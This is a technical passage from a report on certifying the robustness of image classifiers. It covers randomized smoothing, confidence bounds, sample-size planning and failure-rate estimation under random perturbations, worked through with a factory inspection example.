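For the factory's cracked bracket, 99,000 of 100,000 copies agreed, which gave a radius of 0.57 at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. If 990 of 1,000 copies had agreed, the share would be the same, but the lower bound on the true share would drop to 0.976 and the radius to 0.49. With 99 of 100, the radius would be 0.34. An unlimited number of copies with 99% agreement would give 0.58, so most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand copies.

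The loss over a whole dataset is somewhat larger. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) measured the average certified radius for the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues at α = 0.001. Going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 reduced it by 13 to 19% on CIFAR-10 and by 18 to 30% on ImageNet, depending on σ. The paper also derives a planning formula, in which the average radius is smaller than with unlimited sampling by a fraction of about *cz*/√*n*, where *z* is 3.09 for α = 0.001 and *c* lies between 1.64 and 2. The formula predicts a loss of only 12 to 14% for the same cut in copies, which is too low for ImageNet.

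The formula from Seferis and colleagues uses the normal approximation, which replaces the exact bound with *p̂* − *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed share. This is acceptable for planning, and they still compute their certificates with Clopper-Pearson. The approximation is unsafe in the certificate itself because it assumes a symmetrical distribution, and the distribution of a share close to one is skewed. If 999 of 1,000 copies agree, the approximation gives a radius of 2.64σ, while the exact bound gives 2.36σ. If all 1,000 agree, the square root is zero, so the approximate lower bound is exactly 1 and the radius is infinite. A model with a true share of 99.9% gets this result in 37% of runs, and each of those runs would produce a false certificate, although the tester promised at most 0.1%.

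### The ceiling set by the sample

When all *n* copies agree, the exact bound takes a simple form. The probability that *n* independent copies all come out as A is *pⁿ*, and *pⁿ* exceeds α exactly when *p* exceeds α^(1/*n*). The lower bound is therefore α^(1/*n*), and the largest radius that the sample can support is

*R*_max = σΦ⁻¹( α^(1/*n*) ).

With α = 0.001 and *n* = 100,000, α^(1/*n*) is 0.99993 and the ceiling is about 3.81σ. A different formula for the bound would not raise this ceiling. If the true share is just above α^(1/*n*), all copies agree with a probability just above α, so a rule that reported a larger radius for a unanimous sample could be wrong with probability greater than α.

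Adding noisy copies raises the largest radius that can be certified, but very slowly. At α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 3σ takes about 5,100 copies, all classified the same way, while 4σ takes about 218,000 and 5σ takes 24 million. A vendor who wants a much larger radius has to raise σ instead, and the added noise lowers accuracy.

The ImageNet results in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) show this ceiling. At σ = 0.5, they used 144,400 copies of every image and could certify none of the images at a radius of 2.0, which equals 4σ. When they divided the same total number of copies unevenly, with up to 500,000 for the images that needed them, they certified 29.8% of the images with the same model.

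A buyer can also use the ceiling to check a vendor's figures without running anything. If a vendor reports a radius of 1.2 at σ = 0.25 from 100,000 copies at α = 0.001, the figure is wrong, because the ceiling for those settings is 0.95.

Voráček softens the ceiling slightly by adding a random number to the calculation. The randomized Clopper-Pearson interval draws *w* uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives the outcome "exactly *k* copies agree" only the weight *w*:

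*p*_low = inf{ *p* : P[ Bin(*n*, *p*) > *k* ] + *w* · P[ Bin(*n*, *p*) = *k* ] > α }.

The ordinary bound is conservative because a count can take only *n* + 1 values. The tester allows for errors in a share α of runs, but the bound never errs when the true share is above α^(1/*n*). The randomized bound errs in exactly a share α of runs, and Voráček proves that no other interval at the same confidence is better at excluding values below the true share. The radius grows only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.84σ with 100,000 unanimous copies and *w* = 0.5.

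The ordinary bound seems preferable for an acceptance test. In one in a thousand unanimous samples, *w* falls below 0.001 and the randomized bound is 1, which means an infinite radius. An infinite radius is consistent with the stated confidence but useless for judging that bracket. A vendor could also redraw *w* until it was small, and the buyer would have to prevent that.

### False certificates and missed ones

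CERTIFY can make two kinds of error. It issues a false certificate if the sample overstates *p*_A so much that the reported radius exceeds the one the theorem supports, and α limits the probability of this at any sample size. CERTIFY misses a certificate if the smoothed classifier has the required radius but the lower bound on *p*_A is too low to prove it. The usual settings, α = 0.001 and *n* = 100,000, don't specify the probability of a missed certificate. Voráček argues that it is more useful to fix both error rates and calculate the number of copies from them.

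Suppose the factory requires a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25. Since 0.5 is 2σ and Φ(2) is 0.977, the lower bound must reach 97.7%. A bracket with a true share of 99% should therefore be certified. With 1,000 copies, CERTIFY issues the certificate only if at most nine disagree, but this bracket produces ten disagreements on average, so it fails in 54% of runs. The failure rate falls to 11% with 2,000 copies and to almost zero with 10,000.

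The closer the required radius is to the true radius, the more copies are needed. If the factory required a radius of 0.57 instead of 0.5, a test with 100,000 copies would still fail to certify the same bracket almost one time in five. As a rough rule, halving the gap between the true share and the required share quadruples the number of copies needed.

A stricter α requires comparatively few extra copies. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed to reach the same ceiling, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/α. At a fixed 100,000 copies, the same change lowers the bracket's radius from 0.573 to 0.568. A buyer can therefore insist on a small α without making the test much harder to pass, and a vendor who asks for α = 0.05 gains very little.

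Missed certificates hurt the vendor first, since they make the product look worse than it is. This gives the vendor a reason to draw more noise samples, which is legitimate if the vendor chooses the number beforehand.

### Why a second attempt voids the confidence level

Suppose the vendor draws 1,000 copies, gets a radius of 0.49, and needs 0.50. If the vendor draws another 1,000 and computes the bound again, the stated confidence no longer applies to the result, even though the new noise samples are valid. The promise of at most 0.1% false certificates was for a procedure that looks at the data once, and in Voráček's terms, the first test already used the whole failure budget α. Because only models that fail are tested again, a model that should not be certified gets a second chance to pass by luck, and the rate of false certificates can rise above 0.1%.

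With twenty separate attempts at α = 0.001, the probability of at least one false certificate can reach 2%. If the tester instead keeps adding copies to the same sample and checks after each one, the probability grows more slowly because successive samples overlap. But the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray from their expected value, implies that a model right on the borderline will eventually pass. Rerunning CERTIFY on the same image and publishing the best result also raises the probability of a false certificate.

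A tester can plan for several attempts by dividing α among them. A 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues tests an image with 100 noisy copies, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, until one stage succeeds in certifying it. Each stage is allowed a quarter of α, which keeps the total probability of error below α. But the equal split makes the small early stages less likely to succeed, and the method always abstains on an image that would need more than 120,000 copies.

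### Stopping at any time

With a confidence sequence, the tester does not need to fix the stages. The sequence gives a new interval after every noisy copy, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals simultaneously contain the true share. The tester can therefore check the results as often as necessary and stop whenever the answer is clear. Voráček gives two ways to construct a confidence sequence.

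The simpler one recomputes the Clopper-Pearson interval only when the sample has doubled. The first check gets an error allowance of α/2, the second α/6, the third α/12, and the *k*-th α/(*k*(*k* + 1)). These allowances never add up to more than α, however long the test runs.

The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. For each candidate share *p*, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next copy will come out as A. A winning bet on A pays 1/*p* times the stake, and a winning bet on "not A" pays 1/(1 − *p*) times the stake, so the game is fair if *p* is the true share. If *H* of the first *t* copies came out as A, the gambler estimates the share as *q̂* = (*H* + ½)/(*t* + 1), then bets that fraction of the money on A and the rest on "not A". The gambler's money is then multiplied by *q̂*/*p* if the next copy comes out as A, and by (1 − *q̂*)/(1 − *p*)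 if not.

If *p* is the true share, the gambler's wealth stays the same on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, the tester therefore discards a candidate *p* as soon as the gambler playing against it has 1,000 units. The bets do not depend on *p*, and the remaining candidates always form an interval, so the tester only needs to find its two ends.

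To certify the radius of 0.5, the tester must rule out every share up to 97.7%. If all copies agree, the betting method does this after about 460 copies. A fixed-size sample would need only about 300, but the tester would have to choose that number in advance. The freedom to stop also slightly reduces the largest radius the tester can certify. After 100,000 copies that all agree, the betting method supports a radius of 3.65σ, compared with 3.81σ for a fixed sample.

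The savings are largest for images far from the threshold. Voráček points out that ten copies may be enough to show that an image cannot be certified, which makes the other 99,990 in the standard procedure unnecessary. To decide whether a CIFAR-10 image had a required radius of 0.5, 1.25 or 2, the betting method needed an average of 531 to 2,169 copies, while the staged method of Horváth and colleagues needed 1,976 to 4,623. The advantage was smaller on a retrained model, and the saving across all six comparisons ranged from 17% to 73%. In their tests, Lin and colleagues cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds with a fixed 100,000 copies to 1.2 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy.

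These figures are for a yes-or-no decision at one radius. The method stops once it has established that the radius is at least 0.5, and does not test whether it is 0.6. An image very close to the threshold could keep the method running almost indefinitely, so in practice the tester sets a maximum number of samples and abstains when the method reaches it, which does not weaken the guarantee.

If a method decides adaptively when to stop sampling and then computes the final radius from an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound, its certificates don't have the stated confidence unless it divides α among its possible stopping points. Park and colleagues include an early-stopping method of this kind, inspired by Voráček's, in their comparison. A buyer who sees "early stopping" and "Clopper-Pearson" in the same description should ask how the vendor divided α.

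### A different sample size for each image

Chen and colleagues choose the number of copies for each image before the main run. They first draw a small pilot sample, 1% of the maximum, and compute a rough interval for *p*_A. They then use a precomputed table to find the smallest sample that reduces the radius by no more than a chosen amount, say 0.05, compared with the maximum sample. Images with high agreement get more copies because extra copies increase their radius the most, while images near an even split get few.

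For 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0, this reduced the certification time from 962 minutes to 250, but slightly lowered certified accuracy at small radii (from 37.2% to 36.8% at radius 0.5). Giving every image the same 26,000 copies took as long, but the average certified radius was 0.917 instead of 0.958, and the worst loss on a single image was 0.35 instead of 0.05. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller saving on their own ImageNet model, 110 seconds per image instead of 124. The saving depends on how the images' agreement rates are distributed, so a vendor's figure for one model may not apply to another.

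The guarantee also has a gap. The published algorithm reuses the pilot copies in the final bound, even though they helped determine the sample size. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss of radius stays within the chosen limit, but not that the final bound still has confidence 1 − α after this reuse. The effect is probably small. The usual guarantee holds if the tester uses the pilot only to choose the class and the sample size, and computes the bound from fresh copies. With a maximum sample size of 100,000, this adds at most 1,000 runs per image.

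### Methods that predict or approximate the radius

Three more recent methods change what the tester computes rather than how many copies the tester draws, and the guarantee fares differently in each.

RRISE, the surrogate method of Park and colleagues, keeps only a marginal guarantee, because its correction comes from calibration images. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues allowed a total error of 25% for both RRISE and the sampling methods they compared it with, and the close agreement between them holds at that level. A buyer who wants α = 0.001 would need at least about 1,000 calibration images, and with that few, the worst prediction among them would set the correction for every image. Compared with sampling methods that already adapt the number of copies, RRISE must process about 200,000 images before it saves as much computation as its training used. On CIFAR-10, that is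 about four times as many images as when it is compared with fixed sampling.

The approximation by Lin and colleagues does not preserve the guarantee. Their method runs the model once, treats the network as linear near the image to estimate how noise would change its scores, and fits a probability distribution to the result. It then draws 100,000 samples from that distribution and applies the Clopper-Pearson formula. The resulting bound is valid for the fitted distribution but not for the model's actual votes, however many samples are drawn. Lin and colleagues prove that one of their approximation steps is accurate when the scores vary little, but they do not lower the certificate to account for the remaining error. The mismatch appears on CIFAR-10 as well as on ImageNet: for a model trained without noise, their method certifies 85.4% of images at radius 0, while counting the votes certifies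 8.4%.

Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, uses real votes and tries to certify larger radii from them when there are many classes. The standard way to use the full radius formula is to split α between the bounds for the top class and the runner-up. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.61 just by bounding the runner-up separately instead of grouping all other classes together. Liang bounds the difference between the two classes jointly, which avoids splitting α and in principle keeps the guarantee.

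However, the published results are hard to reconcile with it. Up to 2.5 on Liang's scale, the new method certifies at most 5.5% more images than the standard one. At 3.0 the standard method drops to zero, as expected at the ceiling, but the reported figure for the new one is 53.8% at every step up to 4.5. With 100 copies, as in several of Liang's CIFAR-10 experiments, and α = 0.001, no valid rule can certify a radius above 1.5σ. Even if the scale shows the difference Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B), which is twice the radius divided by σ, the limit is 3.0. A buyer should not accept certificates from this method without an explanation of those figures. The method would not help the factory anyway, because the factory has only two classes.

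### What a certificate costs

Chen and colleagues found that certification time is roughly proportional to the number of copies. They took 962 minutes to certify 500 images with 100,000 copies each, or about 1.15 milliseconds per copy, on a 2018 graphics card with images about the size the factory uses. Small computers are far slower, even with tiny images. For CIFAR-10 images, Lin and colleagues needed 92 seconds per certificate on a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia board for embedded systems, and 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4. A factory that runs its classifier on such a device beside the belt should compute the certificates on a faster computer, using the same model.

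If the factory requires a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, 10,000 copies are plenty for a bracket with 99% agreement. For a bracket with 98% agreement, whose true radius is 0.51, a test with 10,000 copies would fail to certify the required radius about nine times in ten, whereas one with 100,000 would almost always succeed. A confidence sequence with a maximum of 100,000 copies works for both kinds of bracket and uses the large sample only when necessary. The table gives figures for fixed-size samples, with times calculated from Chen and colleagues' rate.

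| Noise samples (*n*) | α | Largest possible radius | The same at σ = 0.25 | Radius at 99% agreement, σ = 0.25 | Time per image | Time for 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 0.55 | 12 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 4.01σ | 1.00 | 0.58 | 115 seconds | 16 hours |
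| 100,000 | 0.001 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 0.57 | 115 seconds | 16 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 3.64σ | 0.91 | 0.57 | 115 seconds | 16 hours |
| 218,000 | 0.001 | 4.00σ | 1.00 | 0.58 | 4 minutes | 35 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 0.58 | 19 minutes | 6.7 days |

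## Estimating the failure rate under random perturbations

A smoothing certificate can take 100,000 runs per image and applies only to a classifier that votes over noisy copies. If nobody is trying to fool the factory's inspection system, the buyer may need only the weaker claim that random disturbances of a stated kind rarely change the result. The buyer can test this claim on the base classifier as delivered, often with a few thousand runs.

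### One image and the whole line

The failure rate for one image, *p*(*x*), is the share of random perturbations that change or spoil the output. For the whole production line, the corresponding figure is the average

*p̄* = E[ *p*(*X*) ],

where *X* is a random image from the line. Zhao calls one minus this average total statistical robustness. The single figure that Mu and Lim propose, which they call tower robustness, differs only in counting correct answers instead of unchanged ones.

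To estimate *p*(*x*) by direct sampling, the tester takes four steps:

1. Fix the perturbation distribution, the definition of a failure, the number of runs *n* and the confidence level.
2. Draw *n* independent perturbations and apply each to the original image.
3. Run the model on the results and count the failures.
4. Report the observed share and an upper confidence bound on the true rate.

For the average *p̄*, the tester draws *N* brackets at random and perturbs each image once.

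The choice of bound in step 4 matters when failures are rare. Several estimators in Zhao's survey use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any independent numbers with known limits but doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. If a test has no failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, while the exact binomial bound requires 2,995.

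Mu and Lim bound the average by testing each image separately. They use an exact binomial test, with error probability α, to decide whether the image's failure rate is below a tolerance κ. If a share *P* of the images passes, their lower limit on the probability of a correct answer is (1 − κ)(*P* − α)/(1 + α). They tested six networks on 10,000 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, the best network had a lower limit of just over 90.6%, and the next best slightly above 80%.

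The formula is very conservative. With κ and α both at their default of 10%, a network that passed on every image would score only 73.6%, so the higher figures require stricter settings. The formula also treats the share of test images that pass as the share in the population. A buyer who only wants the average accuracy can avoid both problems by perturbing each of 10,000 random images once. If 9,500 results are correct, the exact lower bound is 94.6% at 95% confidence. Mu and Lim's approach is more useful when some images have deterministic certificates, because the calculation can use a failure rate of zero for those images.

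Training also affects how failures are spread across images, which an average doesn't show. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) compared a CIFAR-10 network trained on uniform noise of up to 40 levels per pixel with one trained on adversarial examples. The noise-trained network did better on average because it was partly robust on many images. The adversarially trained network was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on any given image. A factory might still prefer the adversarially trained network, because staff could learn which brackets it handles unreliably and send those to a person.

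### Which noise, and how much

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse with Gaussian noise than with uniform noise of the same nominal size. A network trained on adversarial examples was much less sensitive to the shape of the noise. At a noise size of 0.12, or about 31 grey levels, the ordinary network kept the right class for 47% of perturbations with uniform noise, 31% with Gaussian noise and 30% with Laplace noise. The adversarially trained network kept the right class for 95%, 92% and 91%.

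The "size" of random noise can mean its bound or its standard deviation. Uniform noise between −γ and γ has a standard deviation of about 0.58γ, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ is 1.7 times as strong. A vendor should therefore state the standard deviation per pixel as well as the shape of the distribution.

"Uniform in a ball" is also easy to misread. The volume of a *d*-dimensional ball grows with the *d*-th power of its radius, so the share of the volume within a fraction *t* of the radius from the center is *t^d*. In two dimensions, half the area lies within 71% of the radius from the center. In the 50,176 dimensions of the factory's images, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.0014% of the radius. Practically every perturbation drawn from the ball is therefore almost as long as the radius.

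Gaussian noise behaves much the same way. Its length is nearly always within 1% of σ√*d*, or 224σ for the factory's camera. Drawing uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius *r* is thus almost the same as adding Gaussian noise with σ = *r*/224. For the cracked bracket's certified radius of 0.57, the noise is about two thirds of a grey level per pixel, too faint to see. A vendor who reports a million such draws without a failure has shown only that the model tolerates this faint noise, whereas the certificate covers every perturbation in the ball.

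If the disturbances on the belt vary in strength, the tester should draw the strength from its own distribution before drawing the noise. It also helps to test at several fixed strengths. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) raise σ in steps of 0.01 and plot an upper limit on the network's error at each step to show where performance starts to deteriorate.

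Results at one perturbation strength may not carry over to another. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, trained a network for handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The training also made it more robust to changes of up to 0.2, but at 0.3 its robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

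### Rotation, blur and lighting

To test for tilted brackets, motion blur or dim lamps, the tester draws an angle, a blur length or a brightness and transforms the image accordingly, instead of adding noise to it. The rest of the sampling procedure stays the same. Zhao lists two estimators for such transformations.

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that a robustness estimate depends heavily on which kinds of disturbance are tested. It measures whether networks that withstand one kind also tend to withstand another. When they don't, the factory can't infer anything about blur from a good result for noise, so it has to test both.

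One advantage of transformations over noise is that they have few parameters. Suppose brackets can be rotated by up to 5 degrees either way, and the classifier fails on a range of angles only 0.05 degrees wide. A thousand random angles would hit that range with 99% probability, and a thousand evenly spaced angles would certainly hit it. An attacker who could only rotate the bracket would then have little left to try. The advantage shrinks when transformations are combined, because a thousand points spread over angle, blur and brightness allow only ten values of each.

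### Failures too rare for direct sampling

Estimating a probability near 10^(−*r*) with an error of 10% takes about 10^(*r*+2) samples, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million runs, or 32 hours per image at the speed Chen and colleagues measured. Showing only that the rate is at most one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, or about an hour.

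Multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s, breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. Their version uses the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. The margin is negative while the model is right and reaches zero at a failure. With the settings they chose for their first experiment, the method works as follows:

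1. Draw 10,000 perturbed copies of the image and compute the margin of each.
2. Keep the 10% that are closest to failure, and make the lowest margin among them the new threshold.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 copies again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, and reject any step that takes it below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies in line with the original distribution.
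5. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the copies are failures, then multiply together the shares from all rounds.

If the tester needs five full rounds and then finds that 30% of the copies are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

Each round of moves takes 10 million runs. With these settings, estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes 50 to 60 million runs, which is not much better than direct sampling. For a rate of one in a trillion, splitting needs about 120 million runs, while direct sampling would need 100 trillion. The tester also needs the model's class scores, so a buyer who receives only labels can't use this method.

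Webb and colleagues checked splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Earlier work had formally proved which of 500 safety properties the network could violate. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws found no violation for 8 of the 172 properties that could fail, but splitting found violations for all 172. Splitting typically took 3 seconds per property, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough to compare.

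### Which estimates carry a guarantee

Direct sampling with an exact binomial bound has a finite-sample guarantee, meaning that the stated confidence holds for the number of runs made. Splitting lacks this guarantee, although its estimate is correct on average if each round draws perfectly from the perturbations above the threshold. A limited number of random steps only approximates such draws. If all the copies gather in one region, the method can miss failures elsewhere. Any failure it finds is real, and the tester can confirm it with a single run.

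Importance sampling draws perturbations from a different distribution, called the proposal, that produces more failures. To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by its density under the original distribution divided by its density under the proposal. If the proposal rarely produces some failures, their weights can be enormous, and a single draw can dominate the estimate. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) warns that the variance can be infinite, and that even a finite variance does not guarantee stable results with a fixed number of runs.

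The usual remedy is a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share λ of the draws comes from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, or 10 if λ is 10%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this limit to obtain a finite-sample bound, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same safeguard to language models. Finding a good proposal for images is harder. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried to find one for a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons. The proposal had to cover the most likely failure points, and even this tiny network had a huge number of them.

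Sequential tests have a finite-sample guarantee for the same reason the betting method for certificates does. In the classic form, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, the tester compares an unacceptable failure rate, say 0.1%, with a good one, 0.01%. A running score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, the ratio of the probabilities of a success under the two rates, and each failure divides it by 10. The tester can accept the model once the score reaches 20, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% if the true rate is 0.1% or more. Reaching 20 takes 3,327 runs if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 2,560.

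For very rare failures, no method can give a guarantee from a small number of runs without assumptions about the model. If all possible perturbations are divided into a million equally probable regions, a tester who makes 100,000 runs leaves at least 900,000 regions untested. A model that fails throughout one of those regions and nowhere else would give the same results as a model that never fails. To have a 95% chance of detecting such a model whichever region it fails in, the tester needs at least 950,000 runs, however they are chosen. For much rarer failures, splitting needs far fewer runs than this calculation would require because it assumes that the margin shrinks gradually as perturbations approach a failure. That assumption is plausible for most neural networks, but a vendor would have to prove it for the model on sale before calling the result a guarantee.

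### Training for a low failure rate

Vendors can reduce the failure rate by changing how they train the model. Zhang and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples also helps against random noise. At a noise size of 0.12, it raised their CIFAR-10 network's score from 47% to 95%. They suggest there may be little practical need for methods designed specifically for random noise.

However, their score covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and adversarial training reduced the share of such images from 94.9% to 83.8%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all cases in which the network is right both before and after the noise:

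| Training | Noise size 0.03 | Noise size 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.5% | 79.5% |

By this measure, a network trained with Gaussian noise did as well as an adversarially trained one under strong uniform noise and much better under mild noise. A factory that faces no adversary would do better with the noise-trained network.

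*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes a method that aims directly at a low failure rate. It generates adversarial examples by a random process and gives the most extreme ones less weight in training. With noise at a scale of 0.2, the paper's smaller CIFAR-10 network scored 80.6%, slightly higher than the 77.0% for standard adversarial training and the 78.8% for the best of the other methods. But under attacks of up to 8 levels per pixel, its accuracy was much lower than that of standard adversarial training, at 32.5% compared with 45.8%.

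Each score is an estimate from 100 perturbations per image. That is enough to estimate an average over a large test set, but an image with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100 draws. A buyer therefore can't tell from such a test how many images meet a strict tolerance.

### When someone is looking for failures

Suppose one perturbation in a million turns "defective" into "sound" for a cracked bracket. A test with 100,000 random draws will miss this failure about nine times out of ten. An attacker can instead search for it by following the model's scores towards the nearest decision boundary. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, such searches often succeeded where thousands of much larger random perturbations caused no error. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also miss failures an adversary would find. The damaging inputs may even have a total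 probability of zero, in which case no amount of random sampling will find them.

Even an attacker with no skill can simply try again. If each attempt fails to fool the model with probability 0.999, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The chance passes one half at 693 attempts. A supplier who could send the same cracked bracket past the camera repeatedly would probably get it accepted eventually, even though the failure rate never rose above 0.1%. The factory can limit this by recording rejected parts and refusing to inspect them again.

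The attack is worse if the supplier has a copy of the model and can alter image files. The supplier can then make the attempts in private and keep the perturbation that worked. The base classifier always gives the same answer to the same file, so that perturbation will succeed every time on that image. The 0.1% failure rate doesn't apply here because it assumes that perturbations are drawn at random.

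### When the measure is the right one

For natural disturbances, the failure rate is often more informative than a certificate. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has an ℓ2 length of about 0.88 on the factory's images, more than the certified radius of 0.57. The smoothed classifier would almost certainly withstand such noise, since it takes a vote over copies of the image with far stronger noise added, but the certificate doesn't cover it. Testing the classifier on noisy images measures the effect directly. Such tests also work for disturbances that no ℓ2 radius describes well, and for models too large to verify formally.

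The failure rate also fits the way engineers set safety requirements. Zhao explains that a system that responds to separate demands, as an inspection system does to each bracket, commonly has a limit on its probability of failure per demand. If 2% of the day's 10,000 brackets are defective, and disturbances change 0.1% of the correct "defective" results to "sound", one additional bad bracket gets through about every five days. The factory can compare that figure with the cost of a complaint, but it also has to add the defects that the model misses without any disturbance and allow for later checks.

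The estimated failure rate depends on the perturbation distribution, so a vendor can choose mild noise and truthfully report a tiny failure rate. The buyer should therefore specify the distribution, preferably based on measurements from its own belt.

| | Failure rate under noise | Smoothing certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about one image | Random perturbations of a stated kind cause a failure at most, say, 0.1% of the time | No perturbation within the certified radius changes the result |
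| Model it describes | The base classifier, as delivered | The smoothed classifier |
| Disturbances covered | Any that the tester can simulate, including rotation and blur | Changes up to a stated size in one norm, usually ℓ2 |
| Protection against an attacker | None | Against every change within the radius, unless the certificate is false (probability at most α) |
| Runs to test one image | About 3,000 without a failure, for 0.1% at 95% confidence | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 at α = 0.001 |
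| Runs per bracket in daily use | 1 | About 100 |
| Access needed | Labels; class scores for multilevel splitting | Labels |
| Effect on accuracy | None, since the model is unchanged | Accuracy usually falls as σ rises |
| Main weakness | The stated distribution may not match the belt | The radius may be too small to cover ordinary disturbances |

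## What the guarantee assumes about the data

A smoothing certificate holds for one image and requires no assumption about where that image came from. Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for any input and any base classifier, and the only randomness comes from the noise, which the tester draws from a known distribution. The certificate is equally valid for an image of a bracket from the factory's own belt, an image of one from another factory, and an image that an attacker picked to cause trouble.

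Buyers usually care about many inputs. If a vendor reports a certified accuracy of 70% at radius 0.5, the factory will read the figure as a forecast for next month's brackets. That forecast can be wrong even if every certificate behind it is true, because it depends on the number of test images and on whether they resemble the future brackets. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, also distinguishes guarantees at a specific input from guarantees about a population.

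### Exchangeability and how it fails

Inputs are exchangeable if their joint distribution does not depend on their order. For example, if the test images and next month's images are exchangeable, and someone mixed them and removed the dates, nothing in the images would help anyone sort them again. Random draws from a stable production line meet this condition, as do brackets that the tester picks at random from a finished batch, but several ordinary practices violate it.

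The most familiar mistake is testing on training data. A model usually does better on images from its own training set, so certified accuracy measured on those images overstates its certified accuracy on new ones. A vendor can make this mistake without copying any files if the camera took several pictures of each bracket and the vendor split the pictures at random, because near-duplicates then end up in both the training and test sets. Comparing twenty models on the test set and shipping the best one has a similar effect. The vendor should split the data by bracket and keep one test set to use once, on the final model.

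Repeated frames also make a sample look larger than it is. If 500 test images show 50 brackets in ten frames each, and all frames of a bracket give the same result, the test contains as much information as 50 independent images. More generally, *N* images in groups of *b*, with a correlation of *c* between results in the same group, are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*b* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. With ten frames per bracket and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 images are worth 91. Brackets that leave the press one after another may also resemble each other, because they share a worn die or a lamp setting, so the tester should spread the sample over several days and shifts.

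Lighting can change after the test. If someone replaces the lamp above the belt, the test images accurately show only how the line looked under the old lamp.

Finally, somebody may select the inputs on purpose. A supplier who learns that the classifier does badly on polished brackets can send only polished brackets. Every image is then genuine and unperturbed, so a certified radius gives no protection, and the test average no longer applies. Vendors can also select inputs, for instance by dropping pictures they call blurred from the test set, which is one reason it matters who holds the test inputs.

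### How precise a certified accuracy is

Cohen and colleagues' best-known result, a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, rests on 500 test images. For a share *P* measured on *N* random images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √( *P*(1 − *P*)/*N* ),

which here is 4.4 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about 45% to 53%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images: 2,000 give 2.2 points and 10,000 give 1.0. Drawing more noise samples per image doesn't reduce this error, because the number of images stays the same.

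If two vendors each report about 50% on their own 500 images, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is 6.2 points. Testing both models on the same images is much more efficient, because only the images on which they differ affect the comparison. If they differ on 40 of the 500, the margin falls to about 2.5 points.

The problem is worse for rare classes. Since 2% of the brackets are defective, a random sample of 500 contains about ten defective ones. Even if all ten receive correct certificates, the 95% lower bound on the share of defective brackets that would receive them is only 74%. The factory should therefore draw a separate sample of defective brackets. It makes about 200 defective brackets a day, so it would produce 500 in less than three days, although somebody would have to find them by other means.

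### How false certificates add up

Each certificate may be false with probability up to α. If the vendor certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001, up to 10 certificates will be false on average, and the chance that none is false can be as low as 0.005%. The average reaches 10 only in the worst case, because at a fixed radius, only images whose true radius is just below it have much chance of receiving a false certificate.

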